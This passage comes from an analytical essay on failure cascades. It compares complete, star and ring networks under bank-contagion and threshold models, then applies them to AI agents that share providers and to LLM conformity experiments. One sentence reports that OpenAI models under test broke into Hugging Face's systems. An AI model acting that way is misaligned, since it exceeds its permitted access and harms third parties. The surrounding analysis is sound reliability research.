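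A bank hit by a shock of 15 pays out 13 less than it owes. In the complete network, each of the other nine banks loses about 1.4, which its spare cash of 2 covers. In the ring, the next bank loses all 13, covers 2 from its spare cash and passes on a loss of 11. The loss shrinks by 2 at each step until none is left.

After a shock of 25, the ten banks together earn 275 and owe outside creditors 280, so those creditors must lose at least 5. In the complete network they lose exactly 5, because the spare cash of all nine other banks goes toward covering the shocked bank's shortfall. In the divided network only four other banks contribute, and outside creditors lose 15. The separation protects the other five banks partly at the expense of these creditors. Acemoglu and colleagues still measure social cost by the number of defaults, because in their model a default destroys a bank's long-term project,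 while an unpaid debt only changes who has the money.

Several smaller shocks can have the same effect as one large one. If p banks suffer shocks, the critical size of each falls to n(a − v)/p, which is 10 in the example when two banks are hit. The switch is less abrupt if banks can sell part of a long-term project early for a reasonable price. For a middle range of shocks, the complete network is then still safer than the ring but may be less safe than weakly linked groups. The switch was abrupt in the simulations in *Contingent Convertible Bonds in Financial Networks* (2020), where the complete network had almost no defaults up to a critical shock size and widespread defaults beyond it. Defaults in the ring and in partly connected networks rose with the size of the shock.

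Even below the critical shock, spreading debts more evenly is not always safer. Acemoglu and colleagues give an example in which each bank splits its debts between two neighbours and the shock slightly exceeds the spare cash of three banks. With an equal split, the shocked bank defaults and both neighbours narrowly default too. Moving a little debt from one neighbour to the other saves one of them.

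The chapter explains the switch through the shape of f. A bank can't pay more than it owes, so once it is paying in full, further good news doesn't help the other banks, while bad news can reduce what they receive. This makes f concave. A bank also can't pay less than nothing, so once it is close to paying nothing, further bad news does no more harm to the other banks, while good news helps them. This makes f convex. Small shocks leave the system in the first situation, where a complete network is best, and large shocks push it into the second.

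None of these results shows how a star ranks against other networks. Most of the paper's theorems require every bank to have the same total of debts and claims, but a hub that trades with nine leaves can't have the same total as each leaf. The exception allows banks of different sizes, but it identifies which banks default after a large shock and doesn't compare networks. In one of the contagion models in *Rethinking Financial Contagion* (2016), losses are larger on a star with a fragile hub, because the hub passes its distress to as many counterparties as possible. Burkholz and colleagues note, however, that regulators often favour central counterparties (clearing houses that stand between the two sides of a trade) because a star with a very robust centre can limit the spread of failures.

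The terms of the debt can matter as much as who owes whom. In a short article also called *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, Acemoglu describes a variant in which banks can borrow against part of their long-term returns. If that part is large enough, spare cash can reach every distressed bank and no bank defaults in any network.

Donaldson, Piacentino and Yu (2026), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks Revisited*, reproduce the 2015 results as a benchmark, in which debts fall due at the moment of the shock, and then consider debts that fall due later. With later debts, a bank in trouble can use its claims on other banks as security for a new loan that ranks ahead of its existing debts. Cash then flows through the links from healthy banks to shocked ones, and closer connections make the system more stable. Symmetric networks such as the complete one still do badly under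 large shocks, because they divide the spare cash equally among all the shocked banks, including those that cannot be saved.

### Opposite rankings in the threshold model

The bank results suggest that the better network could change within the threshold model too, and it does. Infinite networks under exposure diversification are enough to show it, with the hub and the leaves drawing their thresholds from the same F. (The percentages from here on are calculations, not published results.)

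On the complete graph the loss is the lowest x for which F(x) = x. On the star the hub fails with probability F(F(0)), so the average loss is

F(0) + F(F(0)) × (F(1) − F(0)).

With F(x) = 0.1 + 0.6x, the complete graph loses 25% of its nodes and the star loses 19.6% on average. The star does better because its cascade has fewer rounds. On the complete graph, the 10% of nodes that fail on their own bring down another 6%, which bring down another 3.6%, and so on without end, for a total of 25%. On the star, 10% of the leaves fail on their own. The hub also fails on its own in 10% of cases and brings down another 60% of the leaves, which adds 6% to the average loss. In another 6% of cases, the failed leaves bring down the hub, which then brings down another 60% of the leaves and adds 3.6%. The cascade ends there, for a total of 19.6%.

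The threshold model also differs here from the chapter's linear model, in which effects can keep passing back and forth between the hub and the leaves. If that could happen in the threshold model, the star would lose 25% as well, but each node can fail only once. For any straight-line F with a positive slope and some unprompted failures, the infinite star loses less than the infinite complete graph.

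Now suppose that 5% of nodes fail unprompted, 85% fail once half of their neighbours have failed, and 10% never fail. On the complete graph, the first 5% are too few to make any other node fail, so the loss is 5%. On the star, the hub has a 5% chance of failing unprompted. If it does, each leaf has lost its only neighbour and 90% of the leaves fail. Otherwise, only the 5% that fail unprompted are lost. The average loss is therefore 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 90% = 9.25%, so the complete graph now loses less. These figures are for infinitely large networks, but the losses with 50 nodes are almost the same, at 5.0% and 9.2%.

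The difference comes from how much one failure affects a neighbour. A node in a large complete graph has so many neighbours that the fraction of them that have failed is close to the average, and an average of 5% is harmless if half of a node's neighbours must fail before it does. A leaf in a star has only one neighbour, so that fraction is either 0 or 1.

More initial failures can reverse the ranking again, much as a larger shock does among banks. Suppose 10% of nodes still never fail and the threshold is still one half. If 40% of nodes fail unprompted, the complete graph loses 40% on average and the star loses 60%. If 60% fail unprompted, the complete graph passes the threshold and loses 90%, while the star loses 87%. The gap is small in the second case because the hub almost always fails too.

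### Neither network has to be an extreme

According to the cascade paper, these two networks are the best and the worst of all. That claim fails for the threshold model under exposure diversification. Two simple counterexamples are a very long ring, where each node has two neighbours, and a network of separate pairs.

| Average loss, infinite networks | F(x) = 0.1 + 0.6x | 5% fail unprompted, 85% at half |
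|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 25.0% | 5.0% |
| Star | 19.6% | 9.25% |
| Ring | 18.6% | 52.2% |
| Separate pairs | 16.0% | 9.25% |

In the first column, the ring and the pairs both lose less than the star, so the star doesn't have the lowest loss. In the second, the complete graph has the lowest possible loss, since 5% of nodes fail whatever the network, but the star's loss is far below the maximum. On a ring, one failed neighbour is half of a node's neighbours, so a failure spreads in both directions until it reaches a node that never fails. The ring's fragility matches the bank results for small shocks, where the ring was also the worst network and the complete network was the best.

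These counterexamples don't contradict the published claim, which covers only "many models". But they mean nobody can use the claim to choose a layout without knowing F, even in a system that fits the threshold model perfectly.

The answer also depends on the load rule. Under damage diversification, the failure of a hub adds almost no load to any single leaf of a very large star. As long as F doesn't jump just above zero, the star then loses only the nodes that fail unprompted, which is the smallest loss possible in any network. This loss is 10% in the first example and 5% in the second, where the complete graph loses the same share.

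### How reliable the hub has to be

Both examples gave the hub the same chance of being weak as any leaf. An organisation can often make the hub sturdier, by testing it more carefully or keeping a spare. If the hub fails with probability H, the average loss on a very large star under exposure diversification is

F(0) + H × (F(1) − F(0)).

The star loses less on average than the complete graph until the hub's failure probability, H, reaches the value at which the two losses are equal. With F(x) = 0.1 + 0.6x, that value is 25%. The unimproved hub fails in 16% of cases, so the star already loses less. If the hub failed in only 1% of cases, the star's average loss would fall to 10.6%.

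There is no such margin in the example where 5% of nodes fail unprompted and most of the rest fail once half their neighbors have failed. The complete graph loses only the 5% that fail anyway, while a star whose hub fails just 1% of the time loses slightly more, 5.85% on average. If 60% of nodes fail unprompted, the complete graph loses 90%, and the star loses less on average unless its hub always fails.

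## Whether agents with one provider form a star or a complete graph

These comparisons assume that the analyst knows which network describes a system. Suppose 50 companies each run one agent, all 50 agents use the same provider's model, and no agent exchanges messages with another. The agents are the leaves of a star if the provider counts as a node, but they form a complete graph if sharing a provider counts as a link between agents. Both networks describe the same deployment, but they require different formulas. Someone who still believed that stars and complete graphs are opposite extremes could put this deployment at either extreme.

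### Three forecasts for the same agents

Suppose the provider fails with probability 0.01 in a given week. While it works, 2% of agents fail for reasons of their own, such as a bug in the customer's code. When it goes down, 95% of agents fail. (These numbers are invented, and the results below are calculations from them unless a source is named.)

If influence runs only from the provider to the agents, the average loss is

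0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 95% = 2.93% of agents.

In 99 weeks out of 100 the loss is close to 2%, and in the remaining week it is close to 95%.

The complete graph needs a response function, which specifies how agents react to each other's failures. Suppose 2% of agents fail unprompted and the rest fail only if half their neighbours have. The forecast is then a 2% loss with practically no chance of a large event. This forecast omits the provider's outage because the graph has no node for the provider.

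Physicists have modeled groups of companies in both ways. *Percolation in networks composed of connectivity and dependency links* (Bashan, Parshani and Havlin, 2011) treats companies with the same owner as a group in which one failure brings down all the others, because the owner may no longer be able to finance them. *Percolation of networks with directed dependency links* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2016) uses one-way links instead, so that subsidiaries depend on the parent company but not the reverse. If the 50 agents formed a group of the first kind, a single bug would stop all of them.

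| Drawing of the 50 agents | Average loss | Chance of losing at least half |
|---|---|---|
| One-way star with the provider as hub | 2.93% | 1% |
| Complete graph, agents fail at half | 2% | less than one in a billion |
| Complete graph, one failure stops all | 64% | 64% |

Agents with one provider form a one-way star. A bug in one company's agent doesn't affect an unrelated company's agent just because both use the same model, so the links between agents in a complete graph would not carry failures.

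### Why a better fit doesn't rescue the complete graph

An analyst with past failure data could adjust the thresholds until the complete graph gave a sensible forecast. Suppose each agent has a 2% chance of failing unprompted in a given week, and a 95% chance of having failed by the time 8% of its neighbours have failed. With 50 agents, four unprompted failures are enough to start a collapse, which happens in 1.8% of weeks. The true rate is 1%, and a year or two of data would probably be too little to distinguish the two rates.

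The fitted model gives wrong forecasts as soon as the system changes. With 1,000 agents, a collapse would need 80 unprompted failures in a week that normally has about 20, so the model would give it almost no probability. The provider would still go down in 1% of weeks. The model would also lead the companies to choose the wrong repair. If they halved their own bug rate, the model's forecast for 50 agents would fall from 1.8% to about 0.16%, but the real chance of losing nearly all of them would stay at 1%.

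Replacing shared providers with links between their users is what network scientists call a one-mode projection. *A simple bipartite graph projection model for clustering in networks* (2020) describes the method, which starts from a network with two types of node, keeps one type and links any two nodes that shared a neighbour. Different networks can have the same projection. *Bi-clique Communities* (2007) shows three networks that all become the complete graph of four nodes, including one in which each of the six pairs of nodes is connected through its own intermediate node.

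A projection that links agents sharing a service could give the same complete graph for two groups with very different risks of failing together. Suppose four agents all need the same service, while in a second group of four, each pair shares a separate service and each agent needs all three of its services. If every service fails independently 1% of the time, the whole first group fails 1% of the time. The whole second group fails only about 0.03% of the time, although each of its agents fails about 3% of the time.

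Lee, Alves and Amaral (2021), in *Spreader events and the limitations of projected networks*, compared models of transmission on networks with several types of node and on projections of those networks. The results could differ sharply in the final outcome, the variation between runs, and how the spread unfolded. Their models describe transmission through contact, not a provider outage, but projection loses the same information in both cases.

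### Links that work in one direction

A star has the right nodes, with the provider as the hub and its customers' agents as the leaves. But the exact star formula comes from a model with two-way links, in which failed leaves also put load on the hub. That doesn't fit a provider with thousands of customers, which doesn't go down because one customer's agent has a bug.

The formula still covers this case because the hub can have its own response function. If that function is 0.01 at every load, failed agents have no effect on the provider, and the case in which leaves bring down the hub has probability zero. Each agent fails independently with probability 0.02 if the provider is up and 0.95 if it is down, and no failure passes from one agent to another.

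Results for the ordinary star don't necessarily apply when the leaves can't affect the hub. In the earlier example with F(x) = 0.1 + 0.6x, the very large star lost 19.6% of its nodes on average, but the average falls to 16% under this restriction. The one-way star in the handbook chapter by Acemoglu and colleagues is closer to a provider and its customers in this respect, though its smooth responses to small shocks don't describe an outage.

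Exposure diversification is the load rule that suits agents that lose their only provider. Damage diversification models failures incorrectly in both directions, because the provider's failure would barely affect the agents, while any failed agent would put a full unit of load on the provider.

Agents can harm a provider, though. If 50 agents share one account with a usage limit, an agent stuck in a loop could use up the allowance and stop the other 49. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for many others. In such cases a failure can travel from an agent to the centre and out to other agents, so the star needs links in both directions.

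Links between agents need the same check. *Recursive Governance* (2026) draws a one-way link from agent A to agent B if B uses A's output or calls A as a tool. But when B calls A, it also sends A an input, so a failure can pass from B to A, which the one-way link would miss. In the earlier example, the booking agent bought the wrong ticket because of the request its caller sent.

### Message links on top of a shared provider

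Suppose the 50 agents all exchange messages with one another and still share a provider. If a single network includes both the message links and the provider links, each agent's 50 neighbours are the 49 other agents and the provider. Under exposure diversification, a provider outage then adds only 1/50 to an agent's load, the same as one other agent sending bad messages. Adding message links would therefore seem to make the agents almost immune to a provider outage.

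Researchers avoid this problem by using layers, which are separate sets of links on the same nodes. *Systemic risk in multiplex networks with asymmetric coupling and threshold feedback* (Burkholz, Leduc and colleagues, 2015) models firms with a core business on one layer and a subsidiary business on the other. Failures spread within each layer by exposure diversification. If a firm's core business fails, its subsidiary fails too. If only the subsidiary fails, the core business's threshold falls by a fixed fraction, called the coupling strength.

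They calculated the results for large random networks in which each business had about five neighbours, and checked them against simulations with 10,000 firms. The core thresholds averaged 0.3. Below a coupling strength of about 0.2, even the failure of every subsidiary didn't set off a large cascade in the core layer. Above it, a small change in the subsidiaries' thresholds could move the core layer from almost no failures to almost total failure. A typical core business with four neighbours and a threshold of 0.3 survives the failure of one neighbour, which is a load of 0.25. But if its subsidiary's failure cuts that threshold by a fifth, to 0.24, the same load brings it down, which is why the change comes at a coupling strength of about 0.2.

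Merging the layers into one network by adding up each firm's links and thresholds overstated the risk when the coupling was weak and usually understated it when the coupling was strong.

Something similar could happen to agents if a provider released a faulty update. Suppose that in a large team where everyone exchanges messages, 2% of agents fail unprompted, 5% never fail, and the rest fail once half the team has failed. The update then makes 30% of agents give wrong answers and lowers the others' thresholds from a half to a quarter. Without message links, 30% of the team would fail. With them, the 30% exceeds the new threshold, so failures spread to 95% of the team. If the thresholds had stayed at a half, failures would have stopped at 30%.

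The exact formulas still work for such a team if the analyst applies them once for each state of the provider and averages the results, weighted by each state's probability. The agents' thresholds must also be independent once the provider's state is known.

Some evidence suggests that both layers matter. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) found that agents' errors coincided more when the agents used models from the same family and when they worked in a chain or a debate instead of separately. The evidence that separating the layers improves forecasts is more mixed. *GRADE* (2026) records each run of an agent as two layers, one for the order of the steps and one for what each step used. The second layer improved failure prediction over run length alone on three of six datasets.

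A second layer can also reverse how networks rank in robustness. *The critical effect of dependency groups on the function of networks* (2010) found that networks with a few big hubs were the most robust to random failures when they had only ordinary links, but the most vulnerable once nodes also depended on each other in pairs. In this model, a node works only while it stays connected to the main body of the network. This assumption fits agents that need their team, but not agents that can finish their jobs alone.

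### Second providers and the services beneath them

An agent with two providers has two neighbours, so it no longer belongs to a simple star. Its threshold depends on whether it needs both providers. If either is enough, the agent fails only when both are down. If it needs both, for instance because it plans with one model and writes code with another, it fails when either is down. The table continues the earlier example with two providers that each fail 1% of the time, independently.

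| Arrangement | Average loss | Chance of losing about 95% |
|---|---|---|
| One provider | 2.93% | 1% |
| Either of two is enough | 2.01% | 0.01% |
| Every agent needs both | 3.85% | 1.99% |
| Half the agents on each, no switching | 2.93% | 0.01% |

Splitting the agents between providers leaves the average loss unchanged and makes a near-total loss a hundred times less likely, but it brings a 2% chance of losing about half of them. Some products in the index by Staufer and colleagues let users choose among providers. We can't tell from this which row of the table applies, because a customer may choose once and be unable to switch during an outage.

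These figures also assume that the two providers fail independently. Suppose each fails on its own 0.5% of the time, and both run on a cloud service that fails another 0.5% of the time. Each provider is still down about 1% of the time, but both are down at once 0.5% of the time instead of 0.01%. Leaving the cloud service out of the graph would understate the chance of a double outage by a factor of 50. Customers who move their traffic after one outage may also overload the remaining provider, which would add a link between the two.

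The same principle applies to messages. In experiments from *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), an extra route between agents helped a lot if it already carried the information later agents needed, but the gain was below 0.7% if the fault struck before the information reached it.

Finding the services that providers share requires some idea of who supplies whom. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, used an automated search of public documents to build a network of about 4,500 organisations and 37,000 relationships. In one chain, ByteDance gets OpenAI's models through a licence for Microsoft's Azure cloud. The network also contains loops, such as the one in which Microsoft uses OpenAI's models and OpenAI buys computing from Microsoft. If both links can carry an outage, a one-way tree from cloud to model to agent misrepresents how failures can spread.

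Many relationships on the map wouldn't carry an outage. Cen and colleagues include investments and partnerships, and an investor's bankruptcy wouldn't immediately stop an agent from running. Whether a supply link carries an outage depends on how long the disruption lasts. The chip manufacturer TSMC ranks furthest upstream among suppliers, but agents would keep running on existing chips if its factories closed for a week, though a two-year closure could affect them. The map is therefore a good source of possible links, but an analyst would still have to check each one.

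### Orchestrators and core-periphery networks

The star formula allows for influence in both directions, so it fits a team with an orchestrator better than it fits agents that share a provider. An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task and assigns the parts to other agents. Reid and colleagues point out that these other agents usually can't see the whole task, so a badly divided task affects all of them. The agents also send their results back to the orchestrator, which combines them, so their errors can affect it in turn.

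If the whole team runs on one model, the provider is a second hub, linked to the orchestrator and to every other agent. The star formula then applies only for a fixed state of the provider. Reid and colleagues similarly leave the choice of model out of their description of team layouts, and they list errors passed between agents and failures of a shared model as separate problems.

Larger systems may combine both shapes. A core-periphery network has a core of densely linked nodes and a periphery whose nodes link mainly to the core. *A Clarified Typology of Core-Periphery Structure in Networks* (2020) describes a hub-and-spoke version in which peripheral nodes have no links to each other. Banking is a standard example of core-periphery structure. According to *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2020), one study found a completely connected core of 25 banks, with smaller banks each dealing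 with only a few core banks.

The AI industry looks similar on the map by Cen and colleagues, where the most connected tenth of companies have about 80% of the ties. Burkholz and colleagues suggest that such networks can be seen as a complete graph and a star overlaid. This describes the shape fairly well, but the results for the two parts can't simply be added, because a core node's load depends on its neighbours in both.

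The AI core also may not be a complete graph for the purpose of failures. Two model providers may have the same investors and buy the same chips without an outage at one affecting the other. According to the banking survey, core banks often have similar investments and so become vulnerable at the same time. A graph should show this shared cause as a common node with a link to each bank, not as extra links between the banks.

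### A rule for drawing links

Agents that share a provider do fail together, which is why a complete graph can look like the right model. In the original example with one provider, any given agent is down 2.93% of the time. If one agent is down, the chance that another is down too rises to about 32%, because the first failure is a sign that the provider may be out. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) found strong joint failure even between agents that never saw each other's output.

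An operator can check whether this pattern reflects a link by switching off one agent while the provider keeps running. If the other agents are no more likely to fail than before, the graph should have no link from that agent to them. Switching off the provider would stop most of the agents, so the graph needs a link from the provider to each agent. A link belongs in the graph only where one node's failure changes another node's chance of failing within the forecast period, and it should point to the node whose chance changes.

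## Whether AI agents fail at a threshold

Predicting how failures spread requires the right links and a rule for how an agent reacts when its neighbours fail. The exact formulas assume that each agent is either working or failed, has a fixed failure threshold and never recovers. Exposure diversification adds the assumption that only the fraction of an agent's neighbours that have failed matters.

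An agent that loses its only provider mostly fits the threshold model, because it stops. Message links are harder to fit, because an agent that reads a wrong answer may ignore it, believe it, or believe it and later notice the mistake.

### One chance per failed neighbour

The main alternative to a threshold is independent contagion, in which each failed neighbour has its own chance of passing the failure on. *Budget-Independent Influence Maximization in Nearly Linear Time* (2026) gives the standard definition. A node that has just failed gets one attempt to bring down each working neighbour, all attempts are independent, and failed nodes stay failed. If each attempt succeeds with probability b, a node with m failed neighbours fails with probability

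1 − (1 − b)^m.

With b = 0.3, the probability that an agent fails is 0.30 with one failed neighbour, 0.51 with two and 0.83 with five. Each extra failed neighbour adds less than the one before, because it changes the outcome only if none of the others has caused the agent to fail.

If one agent fails in a complete graph of 11, each of the other ten has a load of 0.1 under exposure diversification, and none of them fails if all their thresholds are higher than that. Under independent contagion with b = 0.3, three of them fail in the first step on average. With 51 agents, the load from one failure drops to 0.02, while the expected number of failures in the first step rises to 15. Extra links therefore make failures less likely to spread under exposure diversification but more likely to spread under independent contagion. *Institutional Harm through Threshold Cascades* (2026) describes a similar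 conflict over links between distant parts of a network, which speed up independent contagion but can fail to spread a threshold cascade because each one delivers a single exposure.

Mathematically, the two models are closer than this suggests. *Efficient Algorithms for Influence Maximization in General Models and Observed Cascades* (2026) notes, crediting earlier work by Kempe and colleagues, that independent contagion is a special case of a general threshold model in which the load can depend on the failed neighbours in almost any way. On a complete graph, the exact formula therefore gives the right cascade sizes for independent contagion too, as long as the value of F after m failures is

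1 − (1 − d)(1 − b)^m,

where d is the chance of failing unprompted.

But this F changes with the size of the team. Leaving d aside, a load of 0.1 means one failure among 11 agents, so F(0.1) is 0.30. Among 51 agents, the same load means five failures, and F(0.1) is 0.83. An analyst who measured F in the small team and reused it for the large one would badly underestimate the risk. So it matters whether agents respond to the number or the share of neighbours that are wrong. *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion* (2025) mentions both as common ways to define a threshold.

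### A false claim spreading through a team

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, model the spread of one false claim among agents as an epidemic with correction. An agent either has not met the claim, has received it without repeating it, is spreading it as true, or has explicitly rejected it. Agents can reject the claim before passing it on or correct themselves afterwards, but they can later lose the correction and become vulnerable again.

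The central quantity is R, which plays the same role as the reproduction number of a disease. If all agents are alike,

R = q × τ × ρ(A).

- q is the chance that an agent exposed to the claim goes on to spread it.
- τ is the total exposure that a spreading agent sends over each link before it corrects itself.
- ρ(A) is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of links. If every agent has k links, it is simply k.

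A newly introduced claim dies out when R is below 1 and can take hold when R is above 1. In the general version, which allows agents to differ, R is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix with one entry for each pair of agents, i and j. The entry is i's chance of taking up the claim, times the rate at which j exposes i to it, divided by the rate at which j corrects itself. The threshold at R = 1 is exact only for the model's averaged equations. In a small team, a claim can die out by chance when R is above 1 or spread for a while when R is below 1.

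With a fixed exposure per link, R rises in proportion to the number of links per agent. But agents also need links to check their answers against each other. Niu and colleagues model this checking as a majority vote in which the agents' private answers are independent and all have the same chance of being right. If there are 32 agents and each private answer is right 65% of the time, each agent needs at least 16 links to reach 90% accuracy after voting. When τ is 0.12 and q is 1/3, R stays below 1 for fewer than 25 links per agent, so networks with 16 to 24 links per agent are both accurate enough and safe from early spread. When q is 2/3, R is already 1.28 at 16 links, so no network meets both requirements. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that real agents' answers may be correlated, which would make voting less useful than this calculation suggests.

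The result changes if each sender has a fixed total exposure, B, to divide among its recipients. Then R = q × B in every network where each agent has at least one recipient. Adding links doesn't change R, because the existing links weaken by just enough to offset the new ones.

R doesn't determine how far a claim spreads, though. Niu and colleagues simulated teams of 32 agents, with 500 runs at each setting, and counted a run as an outbreak if at least seven agents spread the claim. At q = 2/3 and a fixed exposure per link, the share of runs with an outbreak rose from 27% with 16 links per agent to 58% with 30. Under a fixed budget, R stayed at 1.2, but the share ranged from 16% to 28% depending on the number of links.

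They also ran an experiment with six copies of Grok 4.3, a model from xAI, on 36 invented questions with two possible answers each. They planted a false claim in one agent and counted how many of its neighbours accepted it. On 12 of the questions, they let the claim spread until it stopped.

| Links per agent | Neighbours that accepted the claim (mean) | Share of exposed neighbours that accepted | Share of the other five agents finally reached |
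|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (ring) | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.200 |
| 4 | 1.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 5 (complete graph) | 1.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

These results look like independent contagion with b = 1/3, a figure the experiment's design made inevitable. Each agent's prompt gave the reliability of its own source (0.74, 0.78, 0.80, 0.82, 0.86 and 0.90 for the six agents) and rated every false report at 0.80. Grok followed the more reliable source in all 420 decisions and answered that it was unsure when the two were equal. The two agents with the weakest sources therefore always accepted the claim and the other four never did, which gives one third. The last column levels off because, with four links, the claim had already reached every agent that would accept it. Niu and colleagues describe this as a test of instruction-following, not an estimate of how easily agents pick up errors from each other.

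The experiment also can't show whether correct neighbours protect an agent, because only agents that had accepted the claim sent messages. It does confirm that more links lead to more agents being misled in the first step, if exposure per link is fixed and each exposure is equally persuasive.

### Who divides the exposure

A fixed sender budget works like damage diversification, where the failed node divides the load. Under exposure diversification, the receiving node divides it instead. A fixed exposure per link corresponds to neither, because neither node divides the load.

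The argument for the fixed sender budget also works for receivers that divide a fixed amount of attention among their neighbours. R is again q × B, whatever the network. (This is a calculation, not a result from the paper.)

But when agents have real thresholds, dividing the budget among more neighbours can stop a cascade. If every agent's threshold is 0.2, a failed agent with two neighbours puts a load of 0.5 on each and brings both down, whereas one with ten neighbours puts 0.1 on each and brings down none. In the epidemic model, where exposures act independently, ten exposures at a tenth of the strength mislead as many agents on average as one at full strength, so dividing the budget doesn't change the early spread.

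Copying a message takes almost no effort, so an agent that posts an error in a shared file exposes every reader to all of it. This supports modelling the sender with a fixed exposure per link. A fixed sender budget would suit an agent that can hold only a few conversations at once. Experiments are needed to test whether readers give each message less weight when they have many to read.

### How models respond to more wrong peers

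In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare line lengths after several others had given the same wrong answer, and many went along with the group. Researchers now run similar tests on language models. They show a model a question with answers that supposedly come from its peers, then count how often it gives the peers' answer.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, told models that they had answered yes or no to a question and that some percentage of their ten peers disagreed, then asked for a final answer. They repeated each case 30 times. The chance of switching followed an S-shaped curve, low at first, then rising steeply, then levelling off. Gemini 1.5 Flash switched only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed, while GPT-4o mini switched when only a minority did, though both models are now old. An S-shape like Gemini's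 is evidence against simple independent contagion, in which the first wrong peer should have the largest effect.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, found a smoother curve. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions, such as renewable energy against fossil fuels. Each agent saw the current opinions of all the others, as in a complete graph, and chose a side. Its chance of choosing the first opinion was close to

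½ × (1 + tanh[β(m + h)]),

where m is the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, h is the model's own bias, and β is the pull of the majority. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. A very large β would turn this into a sharp threshold. At β = 2, by contrast, the chance rises from 10% to 90% only as support for the first opinion grows by 55 percentage points.

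*Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (Banerjee and Moghaddas, 2026) also reports S-shaped curves, from tests in which zero to ten peers accepted a claim about tomorrow's temperature or commute. The models were small (3 and 7 billion parameters). More importantly, the standard prompt told the agent that it tends to accept a claim when enough trusted peers do, so some of the threshold may come from the instructions, as it did in the Grok experiment.

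All three set-ups kept the total number of peers fixed, so the number and the share of peers on one side rose together. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, separated the effect of number from that of share by making all the peers agree and varying only how many there were. They gave six recent models ten multiple-choice questions, each a sentence with a missing word, and asked each question 100 times. The peers always chose whichever of two words the model picked less often on its own. For words that the model already used some of the time, the average shift toward the peers' choice was 22 percentage points with one peer and 49 with ten, with most of the increase coming by the fifth peer. Under exposure diversification, one peer should have had the same effect as ten, because the share of peers choosing the word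 was always 100%.

Counting the agent's own view as one voice would avoid this problem, because the peers' share would then rise from 1/2 with one peer to 10/11 with ten. The averages also fit independent contagion. If b were 0.44 on half the questions and zero on the rest, the average shift would be 22 points with one peer, 47 with five and 50 with ten. But some individual questions fit neither rule. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the peers' word.

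| Model and the peers' word | No peers | 1 peer | 2 peers | 5 peers | 10 peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, "complex" | 3 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-6 Sol, "spectacular" | 0 | 9 | 99 | 100 | 98 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, "relentless" | 0 | 0 | 4 | 66 | 93 |
| GPT-6 Sol, "indiscriminate" | 0 | 5 | 64 | 49 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, "deserted" | 43 | 23 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

(These rows show the range of patterns, not how common each one is.)

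The response to "spectacular" is close to a perfect threshold at two peers. Independent contagion starting from 9% would have reached only 17% with two. The response to "relentless" has a softer threshold, somewhere between two and ten peers. But with "indiscriminate", ten peers persuaded GPT-6 Sol less often than two did, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 moved away from "deserted" as more peers chose it. Extra failed neighbours can't make an agent safer under either a threshold or independent contagion. When the peers chose a word far in meaning from the model's favourite, even ten of them had almost no effect. The test concerns word choice, and most of the words that models switched to were reasonable answers, so these shifts aren't failures like the forecasting agent's 105K.

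In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026), four open models answered questions with right and wrong answers, saw the replies of six peers and answered again. In one test, zero, two, four or six of the peers committed to an answer, half of them right and half wrong, and the rest were unsure. The models changed their answers 25.3%, 31.2%, 31.5% and 34.9% of the time, respectively. The rate rises quickly and then flattens, which looks more like independent contagion than a threshold, but it combines very different models. Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose from 7.4% to 30.1% with the first two committed peers and then hardly changed, while Llama-3.1-8B changed its answers slightly less often with six committed peers than with none.

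Correct peers don't reliably dilute the effect of wrong ones, though they should under exposure diversification. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), a larger wrong majority made models conform more, but a single dissenter seemed to make conformity worse. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani found something similar in *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), which tested 12 open models with peers divided into groups. Models adopted the answer of a wrong majority from their own group 16.7% of the time, and 21.4% of the time when a peer from the other group gave the correct answer. A correct peer from the model's own group made almost no difference. An experiment that varied the numbers of correct and wrong peers separately would show how much dilution there is.

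A threshold is therefore a fair description of some models on some questions. The evidence that it holds for agents in general is weak, and the evidence for a load that depends only on the share of wrong neighbours is weaker still. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models errors among agents as independent contagion and fits the curves to observed infection rates. Its model needs similar caution because a good fit to an average doesn't show that each agent follows the rule, as the 22-to-49-point example illustrates.

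### Thresholds that move

An agent with a fixed threshold would respond the same way every time it faced the same peers. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's results of 64% or 66% over 100 trials show that models often don't, although the random order of the answer options may explain part of the variation.

This matters most when agents reconsider their answers repeatedly. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of accepting a false claim at the current load, and acceptance is permanent. If it draws its threshold once, the chance is still 10% after 20 rounds. If it effectively draws a new threshold each round, the chance grows to 88%. *On the Submodularity of Influence in Social Networks* mentions a version of the threshold model with a fresh draw at every step, but the exact formulas for complete and star networks assume a single draw. The formulas are therefore better suited to agents that read a set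 of reports and decide once than to agents in a long discussion.

Thresholds also depend on what the message says and who sends it. In Banerjee and Moghaddas's experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model, a plausible claim needed the support of three expert peers or 9.4 unreliable ones (the decimal comes from interpolation). A 7-billion-parameter model needed 2.1 ordinary peers for a plausible claim and 9.9 for an implausible one. Soffer and colleagues found that even meaningless labels had an effect when they assigned models and their peers to a "blue" or a "green" group. Models adopted a unanimous wrong answer 13.3% of the time without labels, 16.4% when it came from their own group and 4.2% when it came from the other group.

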